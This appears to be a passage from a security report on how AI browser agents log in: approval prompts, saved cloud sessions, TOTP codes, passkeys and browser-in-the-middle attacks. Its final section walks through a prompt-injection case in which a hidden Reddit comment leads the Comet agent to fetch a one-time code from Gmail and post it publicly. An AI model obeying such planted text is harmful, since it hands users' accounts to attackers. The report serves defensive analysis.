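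1Password's prompts have some advantages over simple push approvals, which may show little more than that someone is logging in. 1Password shows which saved login the agent wants and why. The prompt usually appears soon after the user has given the agent a task, so they have some idea of what to expect. Because of the address check, a careless approval should not send the password to a fake website, but it can still let an agent into a real account that it shouldn't be using.

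A hotel page might send the agent to the user's utility account to find their home address. If the utility session had expired, the agent would have to request the login, and a prompt about electricity during a hotel search should look odd to the user. If the session were still open, no prompt would appear.

The details help only if the user reads them, and the design gives them little reason to. Nearly all requests will be legitimate, 1Password has already selected the matching login, and approval takes one touch of a fingerprint sensor. The stated reason is the least trustworthy detail because the agent writes it, and an agent under an attacker's influence may write a convincing one. Users would do better to ask whether the task requires that account.

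We cannot infer from the evidence on push approvals how often people will make this mistake with agents. An attacker with a stolen password can send push requests repeatedly, whereas a hijacked agent may need only one approval, at a time when the user expects to give one. The number that NIST wants for push approvals would not help much, because it ties the approval to the person who started the login but does not show whether an agent's login is part of the user's task.

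People might pay more attention to approval prompts if they saw fewer of them. When Browserbase announced the 1Password partnership, it wrote that "you don't want to drown users in constant approval prompts", and suggested that oversight matters more for actions such as large transactions. But so far, the main ways to reduce the number of prompts make each approval cover more, such as the 30-day approval and Browser Use's advice to put all the logins a task needs into a single request.

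1Password also asks for approval at an awkward time, on the login page, before the agent has seen the account and before the user can know what it will do there. A user who would never let an agent change their electricity tariff may reasonably approve a login to download a bill. A prompt just before a tariff change would be more useful, but 1Password is no longer involved by then, so the agent's maker or the utility would have to provide it.

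### What it supports now

1Password for Claude is in beta for paying Claude customers on a Mac. It can fill in usernames, passwords and the time-based codes that authenticator apps produce. It does not support payment cards, identity details or passkeys. Passkeys are harder to support because there is nothing to type into a form. Websites that use "Sign in with Google" or a similar option may not work properly.

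1Password for Agents, which is for Individual and Family accounts, also fills in passwords and one-time codes. In *1Password's new solution mitigates the security risks of AI agent account access*, McNeal (2026) reported in October that Muse and SpaceX's Grok Bot were the first agents to get it, and that Claude Duet, ChatGPT Work and dots, and Perplexity were among those due to follow. Dots have since received it. The version that Browser Use offers to other developers is still a preview. It is limited to personal accounts in the US and requires a pre-release version of the 1Password app.

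How much the user has to do in the invoice errand therefore depends on which codes the utility accepts. If it accepts codes from an authenticator app and the user has saved the TOTP seed in 1Password, a single approval may be enough for the agent to reach the invoice. If the utility sends codes only by text message, 1Password can fill in the password but has no seed from which to compute the code, so the agent has to wait at the second page until the user enters the six digits.

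## Saved sessions and generated codes in cloud browsers for developers

A business that runs agents overnight, or on thousands of accounts, can't have a person approve every login. Suppose a start-up collects its customers' utility bills each month and checks them for overcharging. It writes the agent itself and rents cloud browsers from a company such as Browser Use, Browserbase, Steel or Kernel. All four offer ways for an agent to log in with a password and six-digit code without a person present. The agent can reuse a login that a person completed earlier, or the start-up can store everything needed to log in again, including the secret used to generate the codes.

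### Copying a session from the user's browser

The quickest method is to skip the login page by giving the agent a copy of a valid session cookie, which a customer who is logged in to the utility at home already has. Browser Use's *Profile Use* (October 2025) announced a command for this. According to Browser Use's *Sync local and cloud cookies*, the command opens a browser in which the user selects the accounts to copy, then returns an identifier for the new cloud profile. An agent that loads the profile and opens the utility's website should arrive at the account page.

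It gets there without a code because the utility checks for one only at login. When the customer logged in at home, the utility recorded on its own server that this session had passed MFA, and the cookie points to that record. An ordinary cookie isn't tied to the laptop, so a copy points to the same record.

Some sites keep part of the login in browser storage other than cookies. For these, Browserbase's *How to keep a browser automation logged in across runs* recommends saving the whole browser profile. Browserbase stores profiles on its servers, and its *Contexts* says they include cookies, site storage, form entries and preferences. A customer can log in once through a live view of the cloud browser and enter the code personally, much as in Operator's takeover mode. Browserbase saves the profile when the browser closes, and the start-up attaches it to a new browser the next month. Steel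 and Browser Use offer similar profiles. Kernel shows the customer a page for entering the login details, logs in with them and saves the session to a profile.

A fresh login in the cloud browser has an advantage over a copied cookie because it creates a separate session. With a copied cookie, the customer and the agent share one session, so if either logs out, the other will probably have to log in again.

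### Why sites cancel copied sessions

Criminals also copy cookies. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) describes malware that takes the cookies already in a browser, or waits for the user to log in to more accounts, and sends them to an attacker's server. Whether the customer or a thief copied the cookies, the utility sees much the same thing: a session that began on a home laptop continues from a data centre, perhaps in another country and with a different version of the browser.

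Many sites end the session when they detect such changes. Browserbase warns that some tie a session to the place where it began, and that using the same login in two browsers at once can force a logout. Raman, announcing a competing product from Anchor Browser in *Launching OmniConnect*, complains that a changed network address can make a site cancel a session or ban the account. These checks inconvenience honest users who travel or use a VPN, but they also limit how long a thief can use a stolen cookie.

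The browser companies try to avoid triggering sites' security checks. Browserbase tells developers to route traffic through proxies (intermediary computers) so that the browser's address matches the expected location. It also tells them to keep the browser's fingerprint, the set of technical details by which a site recognises it, consistent. Anchor routes each agent's traffic through a consistent network address for the same reason. This keeps the bill-collecting agent logged in, but a thief can also rent a proxy near the victim. These signals become less useful to sites as it becomes more common for customers' sessions to run in disguised data-centre browsers.

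Device-bound session credentials (DBSC), a feature of Google's Chrome browser, give sites better evidence. When the user logs in, Chrome creates a cryptographic key pair for the session and stores the private key on the device (Rubery, *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*). On Windows, a security chip called the Trusted Platform Module protects the key. The site issues short-lived cookies, and Chrome must prove it still has the private key before the site renews one. A stolen cookie works until it expires, but the thief's computer can't renew it. DBSC reached Chrome users on Windows in spring 2026, and Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) announced in May that it was on by default for customers of Google Workspace, the company's office software.

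If the utility adopted DBSC, copying the customer's cookie to a cloud browser would give the agent access for minutes instead of weeks. The customer could still log in directly in the cloud browser, but the saved profile might then stop working, because a provider may restore it on a different server each time and a key in one server's chip would stay behind. The provider could store the key in software and move it with the profile, but an intruder could then steal both. Sites that adopt DBSC will presumably still accept ordinary cookies from browsers that don't support it, so saved cloud profiles should keep working, and remain worth stealing, for some time.

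DBSC does nothing about an agent that follows an injected instruction, because that agent is working in the browser that has the key.

### Filling in secrets by name

According to Browser Use's *2FA*, even an undisturbed session expires, on some sites every day. An agent that must log back in on its own needs the password, and the easiest way to supply it is to include it in the task, where the model can read it.

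Browser Use lets developers give each secret a name and show the model only the names. In earlier versions, the model wrote a placeholder such as "x_pass", and the software replaced it with the real password when filling in the form. In the current open-source version, the model sends a request to type the secret called "password". The software first checks the address of the frame (the part of the page) that will receive the keystrokes. If the developer restricted that secret to certain sites and the address doesn't match any of them, the software types nothing.

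Browser Use says this is "not a sandbox". The model can write and run code, and that code can read the secrets because they are in the memory of the process that runs it. It can also read the password from the page after the software types it. Before returning any text to the model, the software blanks out the secrets, including copies written backwards or in several common encodings, but it doesn't alter screenshots or files that the model's code writes. Browser Use's paid cloud service has a similar weakness after the password is typed. 1Password's extension, by contrast, fills in the form while the agent is paused and not reading the page. Referring to secrets by name helps prevent accidents, such as a password ending up in a conversation record, but it is weak protection if an injected instruction makes the model look for them.

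Steel logs in without involving the model. Under its *Credentials API*, which is in beta, the developer uploads a username, a password and optionally a TOTP seed for a particular origin. When a browser with the feature enabled opens a login page at that origin, Steel finds the form, fills it in within about two seconds and submits it while the agent waits. Since no one has to request or approve the login, an injected instruction could get the agent into the account just by sending it to the real login page.

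By default, Steel requires an exact match with the saved origin. Browser Use's cloud service also accepts subdomains and ignores 1Password's exact-match setting. It could therefore enter a password saved for the utility's main domain on the utility's customer forum, which would be a problem if another company ran the forum or an attacker had taken over its address.

These limits control where the software types a secret but, as Browser Use points out, not where the browser can go, so an agent that has logged in to the utility can still open a stranger's page and enter the customer's address there. Developers who use the open-source version can separately limit the sites the browser may visit. A bill-collecting agent rarely needs any site but the utility's, so this limit would interfere little with the start-up's work while blocking most of the web as a source of injected instructions and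 a place to send stolen data.

The start-up could also keep the passwords in 1Password. It would use a service account, which lets software get access with a token, instead of having a person approve each fill. With Browser Use, the developer creates a separate vault, gives the service account permission to read it and pastes the token into Browser Use's settings. An agent run that uses the vault can then use every login in it, including one-time codes and answers to security questions, unless the developer selects individual fields. Kernel searches the connected vaults for a login that matches the website and retrieves it when needed, without keeping a copy.

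This leaves the start-up with fewer copies of each password. But anyone who obtains the token can read everything the service account can, without a fingerprint or an on-screen prompt. Because one vault holds a thousand customers' logins, the start-up has to guard that token more carefully than any single password.

### How software computes the six digits

If the utility accepts codes from an authenticator app, the start-up's software can generate them itself. When a user sets up the app, the site displays the TOTP seed as a QR code, usually with an option to show it as text for manual entry. Any computer with the seed and an accurate clock can produce the codes, so a phone isn't needed.

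M'Raihi, Machani and colleagues (2011), in *TOTP*, define the algorithm. It first converts the current time into a step number, T, by counting the 30-second intervals since the start of 1970 and rounding down:

T = ⌊seconds since the start of 1970 / 30⌋

It then combines T with the seed, K, and shortens the result:

code = Truncate(HMAC-SHA-1(K, T))

HMAC-SHA-1 turns a key and a message into 20 bytes that look random. Someone without the key cannot feasibly predict the output for the next step or work out the key from old codes.

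The specification includes a test secret, the 20 characters 12345678901234567890. At 59 seconds after the start of 1970, 59 divided by 30 is a little under 2, so T is 1. (One second later, T becomes 2 and the code changes.) The software writes 1 as an eight-byte number and runs HMAC-SHA-1 on it with the secret as the key. In hexadecimal notation, which writes each byte as two characters, the result is:

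75 a4 8a 19 d4 cb e1 00 64 4e 8a c1 39 7e ea 74 7a 2d 33 ab

The final character, b, stands for 11 and gives the starting position. Counting from zero, the four bytes that begin at position 11 are c1 39 7e ea. The software sets the first bit to zero, which changes c1 to 41, so that no computer will interpret the value as negative. The hexadecimal number 41397eea is 1,094,287,082 in decimal, and its last six digits, 287082, are the code.

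The utility runs the same calculation with its own copy of the seed and compares the answers. Because a code can arrive just after the step changes, the utility may also accept the code from the previous step, but M'Raihi and colleagues recommend allowing a delay of no more than one step. They also require the utility to reject a code it has already accepted. A stolen code therefore works for about a minute at most, but someone who steals the seed can generate valid codes until the customer replaces it.

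That difference makes some of Browser Use's earlier advice look careless. It suggested putting the password and TOTP seed in the agent's prompt and having the model run a short script to calculate the login code. Browser Use now tells developers never to put either in a prompt. Instead, the model refers to the code by name, and Browser Use's software computes it and types it in.

### One factor or two?

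One objection to storing the seed beside the password is that it defeats the purpose of MFA, which is meant to require a thief to both learn the password and get hold of the phone. If both secrets are in one record, protected by one key, a thief who opens the record has both. On this view, the seed becomes a second password rather than something the customer has, and the login has only one factor.

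This is true for an attacker who gets into the store, whether by breaking in at the provider, stealing the start-up's service-account token or working at either company. But many attackers get the password some other way, and the code can still stop them. If the customer used the same password at an online shop whose database leaks, a thief who tries it at the utility still needs a code, because the shop never had the seed. The code also stops someone who guesses the password or finds it in an old log. If malware on the customer's laptop recorded the password and code during last month's login, that code has expired.

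A customer who switches from texted codes to a stored seed even gains some protection against criminals who persuade the phone company to transfer the customer's number to them. Software computes the codes from the seed, so none are sent to that number.

However, the code no longer acts as a check on the agent, because the software can generate it from the stored seed. When only the customer's phone could produce the code, an injected instruction could send the agent to the login page, but the agent couldn't get past the code prompt. The stored seed also weakens step-up authentication. If the utility asks for a new code before changing the bank details, Steel would probably provide one, since it enters a code whenever it detects a field for one.

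Phishing and cookie theft bypass the code no matter where the customer keeps the seed. The utility must also keep a copy of every seed, so a break-in at the utility could expose the customer's seed. M'Raihi and colleagues recommend that sites encrypt the seeds with tamper-resistant hardware and decrypt each one only when needed.

The stored seed adds risk even though someone who broke in could take the saved cookies anyway. Cookies expire, and the utility can cancel the sessions they belong to. With the password and the seed, however, the intruder could keep opening new sessions until the customer changed at least one of them.

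Kernel lets a developer store only the seed and have the customer enter the password at each login, so a break-in at Kernel's credential store wouldn't reveal both. But each customer would then have to be available whenever a session expires, which the start-up was trying to avoid.

NIST's guidelines, SP 800-63-4 (Temoshok et al.), set requirements for three levels of assurance. The second level requires a user to prove "possession and control of two distinct authentication factors". The agent's login appears to meet this requirement, since the utility receives a correct password and a correct code and can't see where either came from. But it is debatable whether the customer still controls a factor that a start-up has copied to a server. The third level requires a phishing-resistant method with a key that nobody can export from the device. TOTP meets neither condition, even on the customer's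 own phone, because its codes can be phished and anyone who sees the seed can copy it.

The NIST guidelines bind federal agencies, not utilities, so the start-up doesn't violate them by storing seeds. But the rule on exporting keys, which was written for very high assurance, prohibits the copying that unattended logins depend on.

### Codes that arrive by email

Kernel marks a login as impossible to renew without a person if it needs a code sent by text message or email, or a tap on a push notification. Kernel advises developers to switch these accounts to an authenticator app where the site allows it.

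Browser Use's older instructions describe another option, which is to give the agent a mailbox it can read. Each agent session gets its own email address by default. This works for accounts that the agent opens itself, but the utility sends its codes to the customer's address. In that case, Browser Use suggests that the customer either forward all the service's emails to a separate mailbox for the agent or connect a Gmail account where the agent can read the codes.

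Browser Use presents forwarding as a way to keep the customer's own inbox private. This is much better than giving the agent access to the whole inbox, where it could see password reset links for the customer's other accounts. But "all emails from the service" may still include reset links for the account the agent is using. Anyone who could read the forwarded mail could then request a reset and take over that account. Forwarding only the messages with login codes would avoid this.

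Email can also carry injected instructions, and an agent that can read a code can reveal it, as happened in a demonstration with the Comet browser. In an example from Browser Use, a tool returns an email's full text to the agent. It would be safer for ordinary software to check the sender, extract the six digits and type them into the utility's page, so that the model never reads the message.

Browserbase suggests turning off the second factor for companies' internal tools, if possible. Where a login needs more security, it suggests an app password, a separate password that some sites issue for software. For everything else, it recommends handing control of the browser back to the user.

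### Keeping customers apart

The start-up may have thousands of saved logins with one provider. The provider's encryption mainly separates one developer from another. Steel encrypts each login with a separate key, then encrypts that key with one belonging to the developer's organisation. It also ties the encrypted login to the organisation and the website, so decryption fails if somebody moves the login to a different organisation's account. Kernel also uses separate encryption keys for each organisation.

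But all the start-up's customers are part of the same organisation, so the start-up has to keep their logins separate itself. On Steel, it can store several customers' logins for the same utility by giving each a namespace, a label that has to match exactly when the browser starts. A bug that passes the wrong label could log the agent in to the wrong account and send one customer another's bill. The encryption would not prevent this, because the start-up is entitled to use both logins. Steel's *Secure Browser Auth for AI Agents* tells developers who need separate secrets for each user to add their own system for matching secrets to users.

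Browser Use recommends one saved profile for each end user. Browserbase recommends one for each login on each site because, it says, large profiles slow the browser down. Smaller profiles are also safer, since a misled agent can reach only one account. A Kernel profile can include logins for several sites, and a browser that loads it starts logged in to all of them.

The live views that people use to supervise agents or enter codes are another weak point. Steel's links to these views require no login, so anyone with a link can see what the agent is doing in the customer's account while the session lasts, which can be up to 24 hours. Steel tells developers to put the links behind their own login. A start-up that forgot might expose a customer's account by pasting a link into a support ticket.

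### Ending the agent's access

If a customer leaves the start-up, Browserbase keeps the saved profile until the developer deletes it or closes the project or account. Steel deletes profiles that nobody has used for 30 days, which limits the number of forgotten ones. This can cause problems with monthly bills, because a profile last used on 1 October could be gone by 1 November.

Logging out all devices on the utility's website should end the agent's session, but an agent with stored credentials may soon log in again. Kernel checks each saved login every hour on its hobbyist plan and every 15 minutes on its start-up plan. If the session has ended, Kernel logs in again with the stored password and a newly computed code. A logged-out page doesn't show Kernel whether the session expired or the customer ended it deliberately. Raman advertises Anchor's similar feature by saying that an agent taught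 to authenticate itself "acts forever."

Changing the password stops these logins if the provider has stored the old one, but it may not if the agent reads the password from a vault. When an employee changes a shared password and saves the new one in 1Password, a service account with access to that vault can read it at once. Browserbase lists this as a benefit of the integration, because nobody has to update the software when a password changes. To shut out such an agent, the company has to revoke the service account's token or remove its access to the vault.

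The start-up should delete the customer's stored login and saved profile. The customer can't check that it has done so, and should therefore change the password, set up the authenticator app again to get a new seed, and only then log out all devices. If the customer logged out the devices first, the software could log in again before the password changed.

Even that may not be enough if someone has misused the account, because an intruder could have added another way to log in. Nat Sakimura's *On NIST SP800-63-4 and the Binding Level of Assurance and account hijack* (2025) criticises NIST's guidelines for letting a person who has logged in with only a password register a stronger method, such as a new authenticator. An attacker with a stolen password could do this to take over the account. The customer should therefore check the account's login methods and remove any unfamiliar ones before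 logging out the other devices.

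## Passkeys when the browser runs on another computer

A customer can hand over a password or a TOTP seed by copying it. Passkeys are harder to move because the private key normally stays with the device or service that created it, and the customer never sees it. Suppose the utility lets customers replace the password and six-digit code with a passkey, and a customer has created one on their phone. They can log in on the phone in a few seconds, but the standard way of using that passkey fails in a cloud browser.

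### A passkey login, step by step

Passkeys follow a standard called WebAuthn. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published the current edition, *Web Authentication*, in August 2026. In the standard, an authenticator is whatever holds the private key, whether a phone, a laptop's security chip, a USB key or a program.

When the user sets up the passkey, the phone generates a key pair. It stores the private key with the utility's domain name, and the utility stores the public key with the user's account.

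At each login, the utility's server generates a random challenge of at least 16 bytes, and the login page passes it to the browser. The browser writes a short record containing the challenge and the page's origin. It also checks that the page is allowed to use the requested passkey, and refuses if the page is on an unrelated domain. A page at login.example.com, for example, may use a passkey that belongs to example.com.

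The authenticator then asks the user to approve. For a test of user presence, a touch is enough, and anyone holding the device could provide it. For user verification, the device checks a fingerprint, a face or a PIN. The utility never receives the fingerprint. It receives one bit, the user-verified flag, which is 1 if the check succeeded. The authenticator puts this flag into a block of data with a hash (a short digital summary) of the domain name, adds a hash of the browser's record and signs the result:

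signature = Sign(private key, authenticator data ‖ SHA-256(browser's record))

The utility verifies the signature with the public key. It also checks that the challenge is the one it just sent, that the origin is its own and, if it requires user verification, that the flag is 1. Then it sets a session cookie, as it would after any other login.

With user verification, one touch covers two factors, the phone and the fingerprint. An impostor site can't get a usable signature because the browser won't request the utility's passkey for a page on another domain. A recorded signature can't be reused because each login has a new challenge.

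All this works when the agent runs in the user's own browser. The agent clicks the login button, the laptop prompts for a fingerprint, the user touches the sensor, and the agent continues to the invoice.

### The phone is too far from the data centre

When the utility's page runs in a cloud browser, it requests a passkey from that browser, which has none. People have the same problem on a borrowed computer and solve it by using their phone. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, describes this method in *Proximity Exchange Protocol* (2026), a working draft. The method is older than the draft. According to Corbado, a passkey vendor, the Alliance moved its description out of a larger specification in July 2026.

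The computer displays a QR code that contains a public key and a secret. The user scans it, and the phone broadcasts a short encrypted message over Bluetooth. The computer needs that message to complete an encrypted connection with the phone, usually through a relay server on the internet. The phone receives the utility's request only after this connection is made, and then prompts the user for a fingerprint.

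The relay would work at any distance, but the Bluetooth message has a short range. The user could watch the cloud browser through its live view and scan the QR code on their laptop screen. The phone would then broadcast its message, but the server in the data centre would be too far away to receive it.

Using a phone's passkey to log in on another computer requires Bluetooth even without the QR code. A computer previously linked to the phone can skip the code, but it still has to receive a Bluetooth message at every login. Meta has built a version without the code for its headsets, whose displays a phone camera can't see. The headset sends the request to an app on the phone, and the phone still broadcasts over Bluetooth before it signs anything.

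### Browser-in-the-middle

The Bluetooth step sometimes fails even for people at their own desks, because the messages don't arrive. Zhao (2023), in *Is the BLE advertisement message really necessary?*, asked other developers why scanning the QR code wasn't enough to prove that the devices were near each other. Tim Cappalli, who later contributed to the FIDO draft, replied that people can scan a code from far away, or from a picture of a remote computer's screen.

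Emil Lundberg of Yubico, which makes security keys, described an attack that would work without the Bluetooth step. An attacker opens the real login page on their own computer, copies the QR code onto a fake page and gets the victim to scan it. The origin check doesn't catch this, because the attacker's browser is on the genuine site and the victim's browser is only displaying an image. The phone would ask the victim to approve a login to the right site, and approving it would log the attacker in. With the Bluetooth step, the attacker also needs a radio near the victim's phone.

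In a browser-in-the-middle attack, the victim logs in through the attacker's browser. *Browser-in-the-Middle (BitM) attack* (Tommasi, Catalano and Taurino, 2021) describes a victim following a phishing link to a page that shows this remote browser, already open at the genuine login page. The Hacker News (2025) repeats the paper's comparison to sitting at the attacker's computer. When the victim enters the correct password and six-digit code, the genuine site accepts them, and the session cookie is then in the attacker's browser. The attack requires no malware on the victim's machine.

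Technically, this is very close to the takeover that legitimate cloud browsers offer. The user of a legitimate service knows whose browser it is and has agreed to use it, but the website can't observe that difference.

A passkey blocks both an attacker's remote browser and an honest cloud browser because it can't distinguish between them. AKAOMA's *CAPEC-701 Browser in the Middle (BiTM)*, a copy of an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, lists as one condition for the attack that the victim's machine doesn't log in with a hardware token, a security chip or local authentication software. If an account accepts only a passkey, neither browser has a key to use, and neither can receive the Bluetooth message that QR-code login requires.

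A browser-in-the-middle attack can still get past passkeys if the website has a flaw that lets the attacker run their own script in its pages. *Defeating FIDO2/CTAP2/WebAuthn using browser in the middle and reflected cross site scripting* (Catalano, Chezzi and Tommasi, 2025) demonstrates this. According to the W3C standard, malicious code on a site's own pages can undo any of WebAuthn's guarantees.

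### Falling back to the password

The easiest way to get the invoice is to click "try another way". Sites often keep an older login for customers whose passkey isn't working. In a test by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, a passkey login to GitHub failed and GitHub's page prompted the testers to use their password instead. A developers' guide, *Cross-Device Authentication (Hybrid Transport)*, advises sites to offer an emailed login link to people without working Bluetooth.

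If the utility has such a fallback, the agent can log in with a password and code, using any of the methods that work without passkeys. The user loses the passkey's protection against phishing for that login. The bigger problem is that the utility has to keep the weaker login method available, and an attacker running a browser-in-the-middle attack can also click "try another way". Someone whose passkey fails every month in a legitimate cloud browser will also have less reason to be suspicious when it fails in one controlled by an attacker.

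A customer who has deleted their password to close off that route can't use this method.

### Forwarding the request to the user's own device

Remote-desktop software had this problem before agents did. An employee at home may use a browser on an office computer while their security key is plugged into the laptop in front of them. *WebAuthn remoteClientDataJSON Extension*, by Kumar, Dixon and Jamal, describes a way to send the passkey request to the laptop when the employee sees the office computer through a web page.

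The remote computer passes the request to the remote-desktop company's page, which asks the local browser to use the passkey. Normally, the local browser would write its own record with that company's origin, and the website would reject the signature. With the extension, the local browser instead passes the remote computer's record to the authenticator unchanged. The employee approves with a fingerprint, and the signature goes back to the remote computer while the private key stays on the laptop.

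An agent provider could do the same. The page that shows the cloud browser would forward the utility's request, and the user would touch the sensor on their laptop instead of entering a password or code. The user would have to be available, as with any hand-off.

The drawback is that the local browser no longer checks whether the site requesting the passkey is entitled to it, and relies on the provider's page to have checked. The W3C standard warns that if an intermediary fails to check, a malicious site could obtain a signature valid for a different site. An attacker who had broken into the provider's page could request a login to the user's bank just when the user expected to log in to the utility. The prompt on the laptop would probably name the bank, but the user would have to read it to notice the switch.

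For this reason, browsers may allow the extension only for individual origins that an administrator or the user has approved, and the specification forbids a setting that allows every site. On a personal computer, the user has to enter the origin's address on Chrome's page of experimental settings, which few people are likely to do for a task like paying an electricity bill. Kumar, under the username akshayku, added the extension to the draft standard in April 2026 (*Merged Pull Request*). Browser makers still have to work out how to tell users that a request comes from a remote machine.

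### Passkeys that a cloud service holds

Some passkeys are already in a data centre. Google's password manager makes a passkey available on all of a user's devices. Unit 42's *Google Cloud Authenticator* reconstructs how this works on desktop computers, mainly from Chrome's code and network traffic.

A Google service generates the private key and encrypts it with the master key for all of the user's synced passkeys. The user's computers store the encrypted key. When the user logs in to a website, Chrome sends the encrypted key and the site's challenge to the service, which decrypts the key, signs the challenge and returns the signature.

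The computer must prove that the user has enrolled it. On a Windows machine with a security chip, Chrome has two keys for this. It can use one without asking the user for anything, and the other only after the user provides a fingerprint or PIN. Google's service sets the user-verified flag according to which key signed Chrome's request.

A user can enrol another computer without having their phone nearby, by signing in to their Google account and entering a recovery PIN. A cloud browser running Chrome could in principle join in the same way, which would give the agent the utility's passkey. The agent would also get every other passkey the user has saved with Google, which is far more than it needs to fetch an invoice.

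Unit 42's *Pass the Passkey* describes what an attacker can do after compromising one enrolled computer. With malware on a Windows machine, the researchers logged in to passkey-protected accounts without the user touching anything. They also got Google's service to accept a key of their own as proof of user verification, because the service did not check that new keys came from secure hardware. They then recovered the master key from Chrome's memory, which let them decrypt the user's existing passkeys and any added later. According to Unit 42, Google currently has no way to replace a stolen master key.

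All these attacks start with malware on an enrolled device, so they don't show that synced passkeys are unsafe on a clean laptop. But anyone who controls the server behind a cloud browser can read the browser's memory, much as malware could on a laptop.

### A passkey made for the agent

A provider can also run a software authenticator on its own server. Developers have long used these to test login pages. Selenium's *Virtual Authenticator* describes the one included in that browser-automation tool, and the W3C standard defines the commands for controlling such authenticators. One setting determines whether user verification "will always succeed", and a separate command loads a private key from outside. Scrapfly, which rents out cloud browsers, documents similar commands, and its presence and verification tests succeed by default.

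To use a software authenticator for the invoice, the user would take control of the cloud browser, log in once with a password and code, and add a new passkey in the account's security settings. The authenticator would create the passkey, and the provider would store the private key. The agent could then log in every month without help.

This is safer in some ways than storing a password and a TOTP seed. The browser won't use the passkey on an impostor's site, so an agent that follows a link to one has no secret to type there. A break-in at the utility would expose only the public key. However, a thief who copied the private key from the provider could log in until somebody removed the passkey from the account, and the utility might not notice. WebAuthn includes a counter that can reveal copied keys, but Unit 42 points out that synced passkeys commonly report a constant value, so a site that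 accepts them can't rely on the counter.

Keeping the agent's passkey separate from the user's also helps. The W3C recommends that sites let customers register several passkeys for one account, mainly so that losing a phone doesn't lock them out. A user could label one of them "invoice agent" and later delete it without changing how they log in. The utility would also know which passkey opened each session, so it could keep a separate record of what the agent did, or limit the agent to reading bills.

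WebAuthn doesn't supply such limits, though. It restricts a passkey to one site, and the site decides what the passkey's holder may do there. Most consumer sites presumably let the holder manage the account's passkeys. A misled agent could then register a passkey for an attacker or delete the user's own, unless the utility required step-up authentication that the agent couldn't complete. Deleting the agent's passkey might leave its current session open.

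### Are passkeys impossible for agents?

Delitz (2025) writes in *AI Agents Authentication*, on Corbado's site, that it is "technically impossible by design" for an agent to use a passkey directly. A passkey request opens a prompt that belongs to the operating system, not the web page, and a program on a server can't touch the fingerprint sensor or enter the PIN.

An agent in a data centre can't use a passkey on the user's phone without the user's help, but this limit doesn't apply to all passkeys. The W3C's definition of an authenticator includes software and allows its keys to be created or stored on a server. If the agent's provider runs the authenticator, there need not be a prompt, and the provider's software sets the user-verified flag.

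Some sites haven't checked the user verification flag. Unit 42 found that eBay asked for user verification but accepted logins in which the flag was 0. eBay has since fixed this. Checking the flag blocks logins where the authenticator reports that it didn't verify the user, but it can't block software that always sets the flag to 1, because the signature is just as valid.

To keep such software out, a site has to require attestation when the customer registers a passkey. Attestation is a signed statement that can identify the authenticator's model and how it protects its keys. The utility could then accept only models that keep the private key in hardware and actually check a fingerprint or PIN. The standard leaves this choice to each site, so whether an agent can use a newly registered passkey depends on the site's policy.

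A strict policy would probably turn away customers whose passkeys are in ordinary password managers, and a utility has little reason to do that. An employer that issues security keys to its staff can more easily insist on them. Even then, attestation covers only the device, so an employee can approve a login with an approved key and then let an agent use the session.

Delitz's other objection is stronger. The gesture is supposed to show that a person agreed to this login at this moment, which it can't do if software always agrees. A site that counts the user-verified flag as a second factor would get only one factor, even if the customer was happy for the agent to log in. Under the W3C standard, a site should not count the flag as a factor the first time a passkey sets it, and should ask for another proof of similar strength before relying on it. The user would then have to take part in registering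 the agent's passkey, but not in later logins.

Delitz proposes that the user log in with a passkey on their own device and then approve limited access for the agent through OAuth, a standard for giving software access to an account without sharing the login. The user would keep the passkey, and the agent would receive a token that might only allow it to read invoices. The utility would have to offer this kind of access. The FIDO Alliance has set up a working group on how agents should prove that they have a user's permission, according to its chief executive, Shikiar. A customer whose utility accepts only passkeys and doesn't offer such access can let the agent work in the browser on their own laptop, where they can log in by touching the sensor.

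## How a web page made the Comet browser give away a one-time code

An agent in the user's own browser rarely encounters login pages, because the user's sessions are already open there. One of those sessions is often the user's email, where many sites send one-time codes. In July 2025, researchers at Brave showed that a comment on a public web page could exploit this access to take over the account of a Comet user who only asked for a summary of the page. Brave makes a competing browser and was building its own agent.

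### From a summary to a stolen login

*Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes an attack on Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity. The attacker posts a Reddit comment that hides instructions for an AI model behind a spoiler tag, which covers the text until a reader clicks on it. A user then opens the thread in Comet and clicks the button to summarise the page. Comet sends part of the page to its model without separating the user's request from the page's text, and the model follows the instructions in the comment.

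The agent first opens the user's account page at Perplexity and reads the email address there. It then needs a login page, but the user is already logged in, so the attacker's instructions send it to "perplexity.ai.", with a full stop at the end of the host name. This address leads to the same website, but the browser treats it as a different host, so the existing login doesn't apply. The agent enters the email address on the login page, and Perplexity emails a one-time code.

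Next, the agent opens Gmail, where the user is also logged in, and reads the code. It goes back to Reddit and posts the email address and the code in a reply to the original comment. The attacker reads the reply and uses the address and code to log in to the user's Perplexity account, with no action from the user after the first click.

The agent opened Gmail as the user would and then typed what it had read into Reddit, so the attack needed no malware or stolen password. Browsers stop a script on Reddit from reading Gmail, but Chaikin and Sahib call such protections "effectively useless" against this attack.

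### Why the code did not help

An emailed code is supposed to show that whoever is logging in can also open the account holder's inbox. This stops a stranger who knows only the email address, because the code goes to the account holder. In Comet, the same agent started the login and then read the code, so the code confirmed only that the agent could open the inbox.

Perplexity let people log in with just an email address and a code, so the code in this demonstration was the only proof of identity required, not a second factor. Requiring a password as well would have added limited protection, because on many sites an agent that can read the inbox can reset the password. If the site then emails a code as the second factor, the agent can read that too.

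The attack also relied on Perplexity accepting the code from a different browser than the one that had requested it. A site can prevent this by tying each code to the browser where the login began. An attacker could probably get around this by having the agent reveal the email address, starting the login on their own computer, and then having the agent pass on the code.

A code from an authenticator app on the user's phone would have stopped the agent, as would a texted code, unless the user also reads text messages in the browser. With a passkey, there would have been no login code for the agent to post. None of these methods would have protected sessions already open, and an agent that can read a code in Gmail can also read the rest of the user's mail.

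### Fixes that did not hold

Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on July 25, 2025. Perplexity had a first fix in place two days later, but Brave tested it the next day and found it incomplete. On August 13 the attack no longer seemed to work, and Brave published its findings on August 20. Tests after publication showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully blocked attacks of this kind, and Brave reported the problem again.

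Brave suggested, among other things, that browsers clearly separate the user's instructions from the page's contents when sending them to the model. The model still receives both together, and Willison (2025) replied in *Agentic Browser Security* that nobody had shown a convincing way to make it tell them apart. He expected the whole idea of an agentic browser extension to be "fatally flawed". Chaikin and Sahib partly agreed, since they also advised treating anything the model produces after reading an untrusted page as potentially unsafe.

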